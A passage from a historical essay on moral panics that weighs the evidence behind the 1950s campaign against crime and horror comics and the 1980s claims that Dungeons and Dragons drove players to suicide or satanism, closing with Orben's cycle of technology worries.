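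*"Operation Clean-Up" and After* describes how Gaines called the publishers together to organise a defence, hoping they would pay for research into whether comics and delinquency were related. Instead they voted to ban the words "crime", "horror" and "terror" from titles, which would have ended his best-selling titles, and he walked out. In September the other publishers formed the Comics Magazine Association of America. It hired Charles Murphy, a New York magistrate, to administer a new code, which it adopted on 26 October. When he accepted the job, Murphy said that in nine years on the bench he had never had a case in which anyone blamed a youngster's misdeeds on comics.

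Most Americans disagreed with him. In a poll that November, 70 per cent said comics deserved part of the blame for teenage crime, and 24 per cent said they did not. Congress passed no law, as Gallup points out, but by July 1955 thirteen states had banned crime, horror or sex comics or restricted their sale to adults. New York's law carried a fine of up to $500, a year in prison, or both.

Canada had acted earlier, making it an offence in 1949 to print, publish or sell a crime comic. E. D. Fulton, a member of parliament who contributed to the law, said he had relied on Wertham's writings. In Britain, members of parliament complained in 1952 that American-style comics mixed pleasure with violence, and parliament restricted horror comics in 1955.

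The American campaign against comics fits Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria for a moral panic much better than the grumbling about early printing does. People were worried, they were hostile to the publishers, and a large majority agreed that comics were dangerous. The alarm rose and fell, with peaks in 1948 and 1954, although the campaign lasted at least seventeen years. Whether the alarm was out of proportion depends on how comics affected children.

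### What the studies could show

Wertham worked as a clinician. He and his colleagues interviewed children who had come to them because of truancy, theft or violence, asked what they read, and looked for connections between the stories and the behaviour. *Seduction of the Innocent* consists largely of such cases and has no citations or bibliography. These cases cannot show that comics cause delinquency, however many there are, though a careful clinician can learn a great deal about one child this way and may notice a danger nobody else has thought of.

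The share of delinquents who read comics has to be compared with the base rate, meaning the share of all children who read them. If nine in ten children read comics, about ninety of every hundred delinquents will too, even if comics have no effect. The comics writer and editor Stan Lee recalled telling Wertham that most children who drink milk also read comics, and asking him whether milk should be banned.

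Another reason is that the children treated at a clinic are already in trouble. Children who read the same comics and never stole anything had no reason to visit Wertham, so he could not compare them with his patients. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the outcome of a case affects whether we see it. It can make a harmless habit look dangerous, because the observer sees the habit only in troubled children.

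The patients' own explanations could not settle the question either. Judges cited children who said they had got the idea for a crime from a comic. Most behavioural scientists gave this little weight, because children can hardly be expected to know why they misbehave, and blaming a comic is a convenient excuse.

The sociologist Frederic Thrasher made the main objection to Wertham five years before *Seduction of the Innocent* came out. In *The Comics and Delinquency*, Thrasher (1949) argued that Wertham relied on a selected group of extreme cases and lacked adequate research. He accused Wertham of making comics a "whipping boy" for wider social failures (quoted in A Crisis of Innocence's *The Other Side*). He concluded that neither Wertham nor anyone else had produced acceptable evidence that reading comics did, or did not, have a significant relation to delinquency.

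Wertham later said he had studied thousands of children and compared delinquents with a similar group of non-delinquents. That would have been the right kind of study, but he never published the figures or described the groups, so nobody could check whether they were otherwise alike.

The critics of comics had one piece of comparative evidence, which they had not gathered themselves. Carl Rush of the American Psychological Association summarised a 1949 article by the sociologist Thomas Hoult in a letter that the Senate Subcommittee to Investigate Juvenile Delinquency (1954) printed with its hearings. According to Rush's summary, delinquents and non-delinquents aged 10 to 17 had read about the same number of "harmless" comics, but the delinquents had read many more "questionable" or "harmful" ones. Rush gave the number of children as 235. *Are Comic Books a Menace?* (Hoult and Hoult, 1950),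 written for a general audience, describes a questionnaire given to over 1,800 children, 235 of them classed as delinquent, so Rush's figure is probably the number of delinquents.

Hoult's finding deserves more weight than Wertham's cases because Hoult also studied children who were not in trouble. It also rules out the idea that delinquents simply read more comics of every kind. Defenders of comics who leave it out make the record look more one-sided than it was.

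Still, at least three explanations fit it. Violent comics may have encouraged some children to break the law. Children who were already drawn to crime may have preferred stories about it. Or something else, such as little supervision at home, may have led to both delinquency and a free choice of comics. Rush told the senators that studies of this kind cannot separate cause from effect. To do that, he wrote, researchers would have to follow the same children for several years and examine them periodically, which was more than any individual investigator could afford.

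His letter mentions other studies, but they are less directly about crime. Florence Heisler found no significant relationship between reading comics and a child's intelligence, personality or reading ability. Ruth Strang interviewed schoolchildren and found no lasting harm to their reading habits, and many of the older ones felt they had outgrown comics. These results are evidence against the fear that comics made children stupid or illiterate, but only weak evidence about theft and violence, which neither researcher seems to have measured.

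Wertham's argument from trends is weaker still. The officials and experts who answered Kefauver's questionnaire in 1950 mostly agreed that delinquency was high but had levelled off since a wartime peak. Yet publishers had doubled the number of titles over the preceding decade. Many things besides comics also changed in the 1940s. The war, for example, took millions of fathers away from home.

The evidence in defence of comics was not much better. Lauretta Bender, a child psychiatrist, reported in 1941 that reading comics had eased one patient's anxiety, and she told the senators in 1954 that the children for whom she made Superman capes had suffered nothing worse than bumps. These were clinical cases, like Wertham's, and prove no more than his. Bender was also an editorial adviser to National Comics, which published Superman. Parents who read her reassurances needed to know this, though it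 does not make her wrong.

### The senators' calculated risk

The Senate Judiciary Committee published the subcommittee's findings in March 1955. The senators reached different conclusions about how comics affected different children, so writers can quote the report either to condemn comics or to clear them.

The senators reported that most experts thought crime and horror comics were unlikely to lead a well-adjusted, normally law-abiding child to delinquency. Wertham believed nearly the opposite, that normal children suffered most. The senators presented his opinion alongside Thrasher's reply.

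There was substantial but not unanimous agreement that comics might harm children who were emotionally disturbed or already belonged to a delinquent group. Harris Peck, who directed mental health services for a New York court, doubted that comics were a primary cause of delinquency but thought they might support tendencies a child already had. Rush called this a "trigger function" and admitted that he was speculating with very little evidence.

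The senators' staff also read the comics. Wertham had testified that comic books had taught him how to steal from a locker in Grand Central Station. The staff found a few useful tips, such as picking pockets in a cafeteria, where the victim hesitates to drop his tray. But most of the fictional criminals showed little finesse or imagination. They shot people, held them up or blew open safes, all of which a child could have learned about from a film.

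The senators rejected government censorship as incompatible with a free press, and pointed to Canada as evidence that it did not work. According to Fulton, crime comics had almost vanished from Canadian newsstands within about a year of the 1949 law, but large numbers of sex magazines replaced them, and the comics later came back. Canadian prosecutors could seldom reach the publishers, most of whom were in the United States, and the public was watching the newsstands less closely.

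Even so, the senators wrote that the country should not take the "calculated risk" of selling crime and horror comics to children on a mass scale. They called for more research, but they wanted publishers to remove anything that might harm children without waiting for proof.

This is an argument for precaution, and it does not depend on Wertham being right. People often act on a possible danger before anyone has proved it, which may be wise if the possible harm is serious and the precaution imposes little burden. But the senators gave too little thought to how the precaution would affect readers and artists, and they sometimes wrote as if the research had already been done. They said in their introduction that it could "scarcely be questioned" that the mass media were a significant factor in delinquency, although Rush and Thrasher had both questioned it.

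The senators had a stronger case against the advertisements in comics, which parents could object to whether or not comics caused delinquency. They found offers of throwing daggers, hunting crossbows and a slingshot that fired metal-tipped arrows, with only the buyer's word as proof of his age. Samuel Roth, a dealer in sexual material, had bought a list of 136,567 names and addresses, many of which came from correspondence with comic book readers, and was mailing his circulars to teenagers.

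### What Wertham did with his cases

Wertham died in 1981, and his papers at the Library of Congress stayed largely closed until 2010. Carol Tilley, who teaches library and information science at the University of Illinois, was one of the first researchers to use them. Wertham had implied that librarians sent him many letters of complaint, but she found a dozen at most. She also recognised some of the children from *Seduction of the Innocent* in his case notes, and found that the notes did not match the book. *Seducing the Innocent* (Tilley, 2012) sets out the differences.

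One passage in the book describes a 13-year-old boy on probation for sexually abusing another boy. Wertham calls him a special devotee of Batman and quotes him comparing himself with the hero. According to Wertham's notes, the boy preferred Superman, war comics and *Crime Does Not Pay*, and the other boy had previously assaulted him. Wertham left out both facts, though the assault is a far more likely influence on the boy's behaviour than any comic. In another passage he attributed two teenagers' statements to one young man, again to support a claim about Batman.

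Carlisle, a 15-year-old gang member, had come for counselling about truancy and petty theft. He told Wertham that a comic called *Crime Must Pay the Penalty* was instructive about burglaries and hold-ups. This was roughly what Wertham believed, and reporting it honestly would have helped the case against comics. Instead, Wertham attributed Carlisle's words to what look like five different boys, aged 13 to 15, in different settings, though Gizmodo's *How one man's lies almost destroyed the comics industry* counts four. He also left out Carlisle's remark that he had learned about robbery from films ("Movies help a lot").

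The changes to Carlisle's story were damaging because a reader who meets five boys in five places with the same story takes them as five separate pieces of evidence. Their agreement makes the story seem like part of a pattern, when a single boy might have been unusual.

Wertham attributed 13-year-old Dorothy's habitual truancy to crime comics and to her admiration for Sheena, a jungle heroine who fights men. He did not mention that Dorothy was a runaway and a gang member with a reading disability, or that gang members had taken her aunt to a rooftop and robbed her of less than a dollar. His readers also had no way of knowing that he had never met Dorothy, who was a patient of his colleague Hilde Mosse.

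Wertham also presented other second-hand observations in the book as his own. He wrote that he had seen children vomit over comics, but he took this from a report by a friend, the folklorist Gershon Legman. He testified that he had examined 500 young people a year for years, but Tilley found that the Harlem clinic admitted only about 500 people under 17 in its first ten years. Wertham also worked in city hospitals and may have seen many children there, so this discrepancy is easier to excuse than the altered quotations.

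In an article quoted in CBLDF's *Carol Tilley on Her Wertham Research* (2013), Tilley wrote that some of Wertham's evidence "was unadulterated." She had hesitated to publish her findings, but decided that she owed it to the children whose words he had distorted, many of whom were poor, abused or black. Ash quotes her as feeling "conflicted" about Wertham, who she believed truly cared about children.

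Wertham has defenders, including Leonard Rifas, a cartoonist and comics publisher, who argued in an interview reprinted by the Seattle Star that critics had oversimplified Wertham's position. Wertham described comics as one influence among many, which might sometimes "tip the scales" towards a crime. He had testified in defence of nudist magazines when the authorities wanted to keep them out of the post. He wanted a law against selling violent comics to children under about fifteen, which would have left adults free to read what they liked.

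Rifas made these points before Tilley published her findings. They correct the view that Wertham wanted to suppress everything he disliked. But Rifas also admitted that Wertham only mentioned the other causes of delinquency and then wrote relentlessly about comics. Tilley's findings make that fault look worse, because her comparison shows that he left the other causes out of cases where his own notes recorded them.

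### What faked evidence leaves open

Tilley's work supports the claim that Wertham altered his evidence, but it provides very little evidence about whether comics were harmless. Discarding every case that Wertham touched leaves less reason to think that comics cause crime, without adding any evidence that they don't. To show that they don't, somebody would have had to compare children who read a lot of crime comics with otherwise similar children who read few or none, and find that both groups turned out much the same.

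Canada might have offered a rough test, since its newsstands had almost no crime comics for a year or more, but nobody seems to have carried one out at the time. Wertham's case would have been stronger if juvenile crime had fallen there but not in the United States, and weaker if it had carried on as before. The senators took evidence about the effect on Canadian newsstands but reported nothing about how Canadian children behaved afterward.

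Tilley's findings about Wertham's dishonesty also give no reason to doubt Hoult's correlation, because Hoult collected his own data. The correlation still calls for caution because, as Rush pointed out in 1954, it fits several explanations equally well.

The claim that comics were turning normal children into criminals on a large scale looks false. More than nine in ten children read comics, and most of them did not become delinquents. Experts at the time mostly rejected the idea, and Wertham never produced the comparison he said he had made. A weaker claim, that violent comics helped push a small number of already troubled children into delinquency, is much harder to dismiss. Peck and Rush both thought it possible. Nobody ever tested it, and the effect would have been too small to see in national crime figures and too mixed up with other causes to identify in a clinic.

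On this evidence the public reaction was still out of proportion. Campaigners treated a possibility as a proven fact, and 70 per cent of Americans came to believe it. But the campaigners were right about some of the advertising. In February 1955 Wertham appeared before a New York legislative committee with a bullwhip and a throwing knife he had ordered through a comic with the new seal of approval. Murphy at first responded by showing similar advertisements he had rejected. When he and the committee checked, they confirmed that children could buy such weapons from a catalogue advertised in 47 comics, and Murphy cancelled the advertisements.

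### The price of the clean-up

The Comics Code had 41 provisions, and the publishers who wrote it boasted that no other mass medium had rules so severe. Good had to triumph over evil in every story, and every criminal had to be punished. Writers had to use good grammar wherever possible, and they could not show policemen, judges or government officials in a way that might create disrespect for authority. The code banned vampires, werewolves, ghouls, cannibals and the walking dead, along with the words "horror" and "terror" in titles. The word "crime" could not appear alone on a cover. Stories could not present divorce as desirable, and romances had to emphasise the sanctity of marriage.

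A few of these rules answered real complaints. The publishers forbade advertisements for knives and realistic toy guns. They also banned ridicule of any racial or religious group. Chester Bowles, a former American ambassador to India, had described the horror of an Indian friend whose son got hold of a comic about blood-drinking Mongolians with yellow skin and dripping jaws. Many of the other rules had no plausible connection with delinquency.

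Murphy demanded the end of all horror and terror comics as a condition of taking the job, and publishers cancelled 35 titles before the Code came into force. By late December 1954 he and five reviewers had gone through 400 issues, rejected 126 stories and made publishers replace 5,656 drawings. Most often they had artists redraw women as less curvaceous, which Murphy called giving them "the Dior look".

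The Code was officially voluntary, but distributors made it compulsory for a firm like EC. Gaines cancelled his crime and horror comics in September 1954, at a cost he put at $250,000 a year. When distributors refused to carry even his cleaner titles without the seal, he joined the association, saying he would otherwise have to close his offices. His comics did badly even with the seal, and he soon gave up comic books. He kept *Mad*, which he had turned into a magazine. Dell, the largest publisher, never joined and did not need to, since few people objected to its wholesome comics.

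Several publishers went out of business, and writers and artists struggled to find work. CBLDF, which campaigns for the free speech of people who make and sell comics, says that Wertham's crusade destroyed the livelihoods of hundreds of creators and publishers. But some of the firms that closed after 1954 would probably have closed even without the Code. *The Fifth Horseman* shows that the market was already glutted by September 1952, with about 500 titles on sale. Hillman Periodicals, which dropped its comics at the end of that year, was getting back more than 40 per cent of its copies unsold. Television was also spreading quickly and competing for children's time. The campaign's effect is clearest in horror comics, which the Code named as a target, because they were selling well when publishers dropped them.

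Readers also lost something, though it is harder to measure. Adults bought comics, especially men in the armed forces, but the Code held every comic to a standard meant for children. About 200 young readers had written to the senators hoping to keep their comics. Some pointed out that Poe and Shakespeare are also full of murder, yet adults call their work good literature. When Tilley began tracking down the letter-writers sixty years later, most told her that nobody had ever replied.

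These losses did not satisfy the campaigners. New York's legislators complained in 1955 that comics were still intolerably violent, and passed their law anyway. Wertham called the Code a publicity stunt and said a mother would do better to give her child a comic without the seal. An age limit like the one he wanted would have interfered much less with adult readers and the artists who worked for them. It might have been hard to enforce, as the Canadians had found with their own law, but in the 1960s cartoonists did start selling uncensored "underground" comics for adults only.

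The state laws did not last as long as the industry's own rules. In 1957 the Supreme Court struck down a Michigan law against printed matter that might corrupt the young, and Ash thinks this made the state bans on comics effectively useless. The ruling did not affect the Code, because the First Amendment restrains governments and the Code was a private agreement among publishers. The publishers revised the Code occasionally but kept it for decades. Marvel left in 2001, and DC and Archie, the last major publishers to use its seal, dropped it in 2011.

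## Did Dungeons and Dragons lead players to suicide or the occult?

A game of Dungeons and Dragons is mostly talk. One player, the Dungeon Master, invents a world of monsters, traps and treasure and describes it to the others. Each of these players controls a character, such as a thief or a wizard, and rolls dice to decide how strong or wise that character is. A player who wants to hit a monster says so and rolls again, and the Dungeon Master says whether the blow landed. Wilson (2019) notes in *Demons & Devils* that a group may keep the same characters for several years.

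Gary Gygax and Dave Arneson, two war game enthusiasts, created Dungeons and Dragons, and by Gygax's account sales at first doubled every year. Critics later claimed that players could become so absorbed in their characters that they would kill themselves or other people. They also claimed that the spells and demons in the rule books would draw the young into devil worship.

The people who checked these charges most closely were on the players' side. Stackpole, who wrote *Game Hysteria and the Truth* (1989), designed games for a living, and Cardwell, who wrote *The Attacks on Role-Playing Games* (1994), chaired a group that defended such games. Their work is still useful because both traced the campaigners' cases back to newspaper reports and letters.

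### A missing student and a grieving mother

On 15 August 1979 James Dallas Egbert III, a gifted 16-year-old, disappeared from Michigan State University. He was taking drugs, his parents pushed him hard, and he had realised he was gay. According to Stackpole, he had gone into the steam tunnels under the campus to kill himself, survived, and hid with friends. William Dear, a private detective working for the family, told reporters that Egbert might have got lost in the tunnels while playing Dungeons and Dragons. A month later Egbert telephoned Dear and, by Dear's own account, said the game had nothing to do with his disappearance. Egbert killed himself in August 1980.

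Egbert had little connection with the game. Cardwell says that searchers found no game material in his room and nobody on campus who had played with him, although Stackpole mentions a game map on his noticeboard. Egbert did tell Dear, "When I played a character, I was that character," which gives some support to the idea that players lose themselves in the game. But Egbert, who had many personal problems apart from the game, also said he liked it because he could leave them behind.

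Rona Jaffe's novel *Mazes and Monsters* (1981) turned the episode into a story about a student who can no longer tell a game from real life, and CBS broadcast a film of it in 1982. By then, federal officials were also hearing concerns about the game. The head of the federal mental health agency sent background information on it to C. Everett Koop, the incoming Surgeon General, after a woman from a group called the Heritage Education and Review Organization wrote to ask about its hazards (Mayer, 1982).

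On 9 June 1982, Irving Pulling, a 16-year-old in Virginia, killed himself with his mother's handgun. He had been playing Dungeons and Dragons at school, and his mother, Patricia, came to believe that a curse on his character had driven him to it. Classmates who had been at the session said there was no curse. One told the *Washington Post* that he had "a lot of problems anyway that weren't associated with the game". The paper also reported that he had trouble fitting in and had written "Life is a Joke" on a blackboard shortly before he died.

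His mother's accounts differ. *The Pulling Report* (Stackpole, 1990) quotes her telling a television audience in 1988 that she and her husband had not understood the death. Two years earlier she had told a police seminar that in his last weeks her son had growled and clawed the ground, and that the family had found nineteen of its rabbits torn to pieces. Stackpole concludes that she either missed the signs or lied about missing them. She may also have recognised them only afterwards, as bereaved parents often do.

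She sued the school's principal, and a court dismissed the case in October 1983. The principal had pleaded sovereign immunity, a rule that protects government bodies and officials from lawsuits, so we can learn little from the dismissal about whether the game was dangerous. *Violence and TTRPGs*, an online history, says that a second suit, against the game's publisher, TSR, also failed. In 1983 she also founded Bothered About Dungeons and Dragons (BADD).

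BADD soon allied with Thomas Radecki, a psychiatrist who ran the National Coalition on Television Violence. In January 1985 the two groups petitioned the Federal Trade Commission. Scheele's *PRESS RELEASE FROM WASHINGTON* reprints their demand for warnings on every game book and for advertisements about the game's "deadly effects". The commission passed the petition to the Consumer Product Safety Commission because it alleged that the product was unsafe, not that its advertising was false. That agency refused to require labels because it did not find a close enough connection between the game and the danger.

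On 15 September 1985 the CBS programme "60 Minutes" featured Pulling and Radecki on national television. It also interviewed Gygax, who came across as callous and evasive, according to a timeline in The Escapist. Starker, in *Invaders of the Eighties*, dates the peak of the criticism to that year. Cardwell later reviewed 111 wire-service stories from 1979 to 1992 that mentioned role-playing games, and classed 80 as mostly hostile and three as mostly favourable. He classified the stories himself, but the gap is too wide for his sympathies to explain entirely.

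The campaign still achieved little, and millions of people went on playing. Some schools did drop the game, including one in Putnam, Connecticut, where a 13-year-old player had killed himself. The state trooper who investigated that death blamed drugs, and the boy's mother wrote that her son had also played Uno, Yahtzee and Monopoly. Wilson contrasts BADD with the Parents Music Resource Center, which had senators' wives among its founders and got warning labels put on records. BADD never had that kind of access to politicians.

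### The list of victims

BADD claimed in a pamphlet that players become one with their characters, and that when a character dies "depression often results", sometimes followed by violence or suicide. *I Can Almost See the Orcas Coming After Me*, a blogger's review of the pamphlet, points out that BADD offered no clinical evidence for this and relied on a list of deaths.

The claimed number of deaths grew quickly. The National Coalition on Television Violence's *Dungeons & Dragons Game Linked to 9 Suicides and Murders* accompanied the petition of January 1985. By October, a *Miami Herald* headline, which *How We Diced With The Devil* (2014) reproduces, put the number of teenage suicides at 51. Pulling later claimed 125 deaths by 1987. Yet the detailed list that the two groups issued in 1985 included only 37 deaths, and the January 1987 version included 39. Stackpole could find only eight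 more deaths in cases that came up later. Pulling said that newspapers across the country had publicised well over 100 cases, and that many more were in confidential files.

Many of the cases that he and Cardwell could check were weak. Of the nine in the petition, one had no name, date or place, and another was an accident. Three involved children of BADD members, and in three more the parents denied that the game was to blame. A detective had said there was "no doubt" that the game caused the deaths of two brothers in Colorado. Their mother said the elder boy was afraid of being sentenced for stealing a car, and he wrote in his note about losing his freedom.

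BADD also altered some of its evidence. It reprinted an Arizona newspaper story about the death of Sean Hughes, but rearranged the last page so that the story ended with a police chief blaming role-playing games. Hughes's friends said he had not played for years, and the police later suspected murder.

Parents who said the game was not to blame had no more insight into what caused a suicide than parents who blamed it, and some cases remain open to argument. One 14-year-old's suicide note reportedly said that he wanted to exchange a world of conflict for one of "elves and fantasy". Stackpole replies that nobody would have blamed Jesus if the boy had written that he wanted to be with Jesus. That is a fair point about motive, since the boy wanted to escape from something, but the game could still have given him an idea of somewhere to escape to.

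Stackpole had faced the difficulty himself. He had lent his cousin Rick a thriller whose hero kills himself, and Rick killed himself soon afterwards. Stackpole never learned whether Rick had read it. He wrote that he could not easily dismiss the possibility that the book had contributed, though he thought Rick's other problems mattered far more.

### How many deaths to expect

Even if every case had been sound, BADD still needed to compare the total with a base rate, the number of players who would have killed themselves anyway. Wertham had the same problem with his young offenders.

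Stackpole took the number of players from Pulling's own book, which put it at 4 million. He gave the suicide rate for Americans aged 15 to 24 as between 11.7 and 12.8 per 100,000 a year. The rest is multiplication:

- 4,000,000 × 11.7 ÷ 100,000 = 468 deaths a year
- 4,000,000 × 12.8 ÷ 100,000 = 512 deaths a year

Even if the game had no effect, about 500 players would have killed themselves every year. The 125 deaths Pulling listed covered the whole period up to 1987, and about half were murders. That leaves about 60 suicides, or roughly seven a year since 1979. These deaths are no sign that players were at greater risk than anyone else, although a few dozen sound alarming when a campaigner reads them out together.

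David Trampier, who had illustrated the early rule books, had made a similar argument in a letter to his local newspaper in September 1985, the month of the "60 Minutes" broadcast. Retroist's *Dungeons & Dragons Saves Lives* reproduces the letter.

Stackpole's inputs are rough. Nobody had counted the players, and writers disagree about whether the 4 million lived in the United States or worldwide. Pulling thought that children from 11 to 17 were the most vulnerable, and suicide is much rarer among 11-year-olds than among 20-year-olds, so a young group of players would have had fewer expected deaths. But many players were male, which raises the expected number because young men kill themselves more often than young women.

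BADD's argument still fails. At the lower of Stackpole's two rates, a group of only 60,000 people would have about seven suicides a year. The estimated number of players would have to be more than sixty times too high for BADD's list to match the number of suicides expected by chance.

Stackpole then went too far in the other direction, concluding that players kill themselves at "a fraction" of the rate of their peers. *DUNGEONS AND DRAGONS (TM) AND OTHER FANTASY ROLE GAMES*, a web page from the 1990s, suggests that the game could be promoted as a public health measure. Cardwell wrote that the statistics seemed to show gaming prevented suicide, but added that it neither caused nor prevented it.

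These claims treat BADD's list as a full count of players who killed themselves, but BADD heard of a death only if a reporter, a police officer or a relative mentioned the game and somebody passed the story on. Hundreds of other players could have died each year without anyone mentioning that they played. Counting only the obituaries that mention chess would likewise make the death rate among chess players look far too low.

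For the same reason, the calculation cannot rule out a small effect. If playing raised the risk of suicide by a tenth, it would have caused about 50 extra deaths a year among 4 million players. Neither BADD nor Stackpole could have distinguished those deaths from the other 500. To detect the effect, researchers would have had to check whether a large group of young people who had killed themselves were more likely to have played than others of the same age and sex, and nobody seems to have done this.

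National suicide figures are a cruder check. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'84 Youth Suicides a Blip in 7-Year Drop, Report Says* (1986), the suicide rate among Americans aged 15 to 24 had been falling since 1977, apart from a small rise in 1984. The game was spreading rapidly in those years and few people took precautions against it, so precautions cannot explain the fall. A large effect on players would be hard to reconcile with these figures, though other changes in the same years could easily have hidden a small one.

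### Studies of players

Very few researchers studied the players themselves. Carter and Lester (1998), in *Personalities of players of Dungeons & Dragons*, gave questionnaires to 20 men who played the game and compared them with male undergraduates. On a standard test of depression, the players averaged 6.70 points and a control group of 76 students averaged 6.15, a difference that chance could easily explain. The two groups also did not differ significantly on a question about suicidal thoughts. The players' scores for extraversion, neuroticism and psychoticism did not differ significantly from those of a separate group of 21 students.

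The study included only 20 players, so it could have missed a real difference. On the question about suicidal thoughts, the players averaged 0.35 and the students 0.18. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the players' true average could have been anywhere from slightly lower than the students' to about three times as high. Carter and Lester also measured thoughts, which are far more common than suicides, and they studied no women. Their results count against the idea that players were typically disturbed, but reveal little about rare cases.

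Stackpole cites two larger inquiries. S. Kenneth Schonberg, a doctor at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York, studied more than 700 adolescents who had attempted suicide and found no case in which a role-playing game was a reason. Beth Grant-DeRoos, who spoke for a Californian association for gifted children, asked coroners in major American cities to review their psychological autopsies, which reconstruct a dead person's state of mind from records and interviews. The coroners reported no case in which a game had contributed to the death.

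These are better evidence than newspaper clippings, because nobody chose the cases for their connection with the game. If role-playing were a common cause of teenage suicide, it ought to have come up among 700 patients. But Stackpole does not say how many of the patients played or whether anyone asked them about games, so their doctors could have missed a link.

Other research bears less directly on the question. The web page from the 1990s cites a 1991 study by Suzanne Abyeta and James Forest, in which players reported committing fewer crimes than average for their age. More recently, *An Exploration of Emotional Resilience Developed Through Tabletop Role-Play* surveyed 109 players about things like handling criticism and solving problems. A hobby probably suits the people who have kept it up for years and answer surveys about it, so their answers cannot show what happened to players who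 gave it up.

### What the health bodies said

Defenders of the game often cite the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, and the American Association of Suicidology, a professional body for people who study and prevent suicide. In a brief 1989 summary of their positions, Stackpole wrote that the CDC had released a report on teenage suicide and that "nothing indicated that suicide was more common among teens who played D&D". He wrote that the association had "no evidence that indicates any games have been the causes of suicides".

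Those are Stackpole's words. He quotes neither body directly and gives no title or date for the CDC's report. The web page from the 1990s attributes the CDC's position to James Mercy, who led its team on intentional injuries, and says that his successor, Patrick O'Carroll, reaffirmed it. The page names no person or document for the association's position.

The wording matters because a report that never mentioned games would also contain nothing to indicate that players were at greater risk. Later writers often said that the two bodies had looked for a link and found none, which is a stronger claim than that they had no evidence of one. Still, both were in a good position to hear about a new cause of teenage suicide, and by Stackpole's account neither had noticed one.

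In its guidance on suicide clusters, the CDC did worry that seeing suicide on television might increase the risk for some susceptible people, although not every study had found this. If so, a national broadcast about teenagers who had killed themselves could have increased that risk.

Players and the association later became friendly. In May 2020 a week of games organised by a Michigan group raised nearly $20,000 for suicide prevention, according to the American Association of Suicidology (2020). Part of the money went to the association's programme for young people.

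### Looking for Satan

After the labelling petition failed, Pulling focused increasingly on satanism. In 1988 she said that about 8 per cent of people in the Richmond area of Virginia were involved in satanic worship at some level, which would have been some 56,000 people. She told a reporter she had reached that figure by adding 4 per cent of teenagers to 4 per cent of adults. When the reporter explained that this made 4 per cent of the total population, she replied that 8 per cent was probably conservative anyway.

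Many Americans already believed in secret satanic cults, and the game fit easily into that belief. In *Dangerous Games* (2015), the religious studies scholar Joseph Laycock argues that players and conservative Christians both wanted a world in which good really does battle evil. In Wilson's summary of the argument, campaigners attacked the game because it offered a rival fantasy. Wilson thinks this overstates the role of religion, since parents with no religious agenda were also campaigning against drugs and explicit song lyrics. Laycock's explanation fits Pulling better than it fits those parents. She objected to another game because its players rolled three six-sided dice, which could come up 6, 6, 6, the number of the Beast in the Book of Revelation.

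The rule books did contain demons, devils and spells, and a religious parent could reasonably dislike them. But Pulling claimed that the magic was real, although Gygax had borrowed much of it from Jack Vance's fantasy novels. She also told police to ask suspects whether they had read the *Necronomicon*, a book of forbidden lore that the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft made up.

The best evidence that the game could lead someone to the occult comes from Sean Sellers, who murdered three people in Oklahoma and became one of the campaigners' favourite examples. In a letter of February 1990 he told Stackpole that he had come across books on the occult while researching an adventure. After he became a satanist, he took symbols from the game's manuals and used his experience as a Dungeon Master to recruit others. Even so, he wrote that the game had contributed to his satanism only in the way that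 an interest in electronics can contribute to building a bomb. He called it "irrational or fanatical" to treat him as a typical player.

His account is plausible, although a murderer on death row may not be a reliable witness. A game full of demons will make some players curious about demons, and a few may go on to read about real occult practices. Stackpole accepted that this might have happened to another boy on BADD's list. But the campaigners produced no solid evidence for the much bigger claim that organised cults recruited through the game.

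BADD gave police a questionnaire for interviewing players, with notes on the answers to expect. It warned officers that a suspect who said several people shared the job of Dungeon Master might be giving them "double talk", although many groups did share it. It also warned that people involved in satanism would deny a great deal. An innocent player could therefore seem to be lying when he answered honestly, and denying involvement in satanism would make him look more suspicious.

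In 1984 Cardwell followed a case in which a teacher denounced four pupils as satanists in front of their school because they had played Dungeons and Dragons before lessons. One belonged to a strict fundamentalist church. Another's parents, who both worked in law enforcement, investigated and confirmed the pupils' story. The teacher apologised, but the school later gave him a merit raise and kept its ban on playing before lessons. *Role-Playing Games and the Christian Right* describes how such experiences drew players together, and in 1988 some of them founded the group that Cardwell later chaired.

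By then the campaign was losing its leaders. Pulling left BADD in 1990, after Stackpole published his report on her, and died of cancer in 1997. Radecki quit his coalition in 1992. He had presented himself as a member of the University of Illinois medical faculty, but the university told Cardwell that he had held only honorary status, which it withdrew in 1985.

The wider fear of satanic cults did far more damage than the campaign against the game. Ray Buckey, who worked at the McMartin preschool in California, spent five years in jail while prosecutors pursued charges of ritual abuse, but no jury ever convicted him. Fran and Dan Keller, who ran a day-care centre in Texas, spent 21 years in prison after children told stories of satanic rituals. The courts released them in 2013, and in 2017 the district attorney declared them innocent.

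## How did these alarms come to be remembered as foolish?

Mental Floss' *12 Nutty Dungeons & Dragons Media Mentions From the 1980s* is a light-hearted list of old press cuttings, presented as "fun to round up". Many of the cuttings followed the deaths of teenagers. Readers can enjoy the list because they assume the game had nothing to do with those deaths.

In the 1980s many parents assumed the alarms were justified, and research does little to explain why opinion changed. Both the comics and the Dungeons and Dragons alarms came to be treated as jokes, even though nobody carried out the studies that could have shown whether either pastime harmed a few vulnerable young people.

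### A new worry arrives

Orben thinks that worries about technology go round in a cycle. She names it after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth had to push a boulder uphill for ever and watch it roll back down. The cycle has four stages:

- Panic creation: A new technology becomes popular, especially with the young. People connect it with something that already troubles them, such as teenage violence, and assume that it affects every user in the same way.
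- Political outsourcing: Politicians win attention by standing up for children, but they leave scientists to find the answers.
- Wheel reinvention: Scientists have no general theory of how media affect people, so they start from scratch. They ask whether the whole technology harms all children, and only slowly get round to asking which children, and which content.
- No progress and a new panic: The research comes too late to guide policy. Another technology arrives and the worry moves on to it.

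The middle stages fit the older cases loosely. Senator Kefauver made a name for himself by investigating comics, but scientists played only a small part in that debate, and hardly any of them studied Dungeons and Dragons. The last stage fits much better. Orben writes that evidence did not calm people down in any of her cases, from radio to social media. They started worrying about something else, and forgot the earlier debate so thoroughly that the next generation of researchers repeated it. In 1935 the director of the Child Study Association of America pointed out that films, cars, telephones and the "funnies" had frightened parents before radio did.

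If Orben is right, an alarm's fading doesn't show that the technology was safe. Parents who stop worrying about comics because they have just bought a television, and now worry about that instead, haven't found out whether comics are harmful. Orben expects that someone will eventually invent a technology that does serious harm, and she wants research to become fast enough to detect it.

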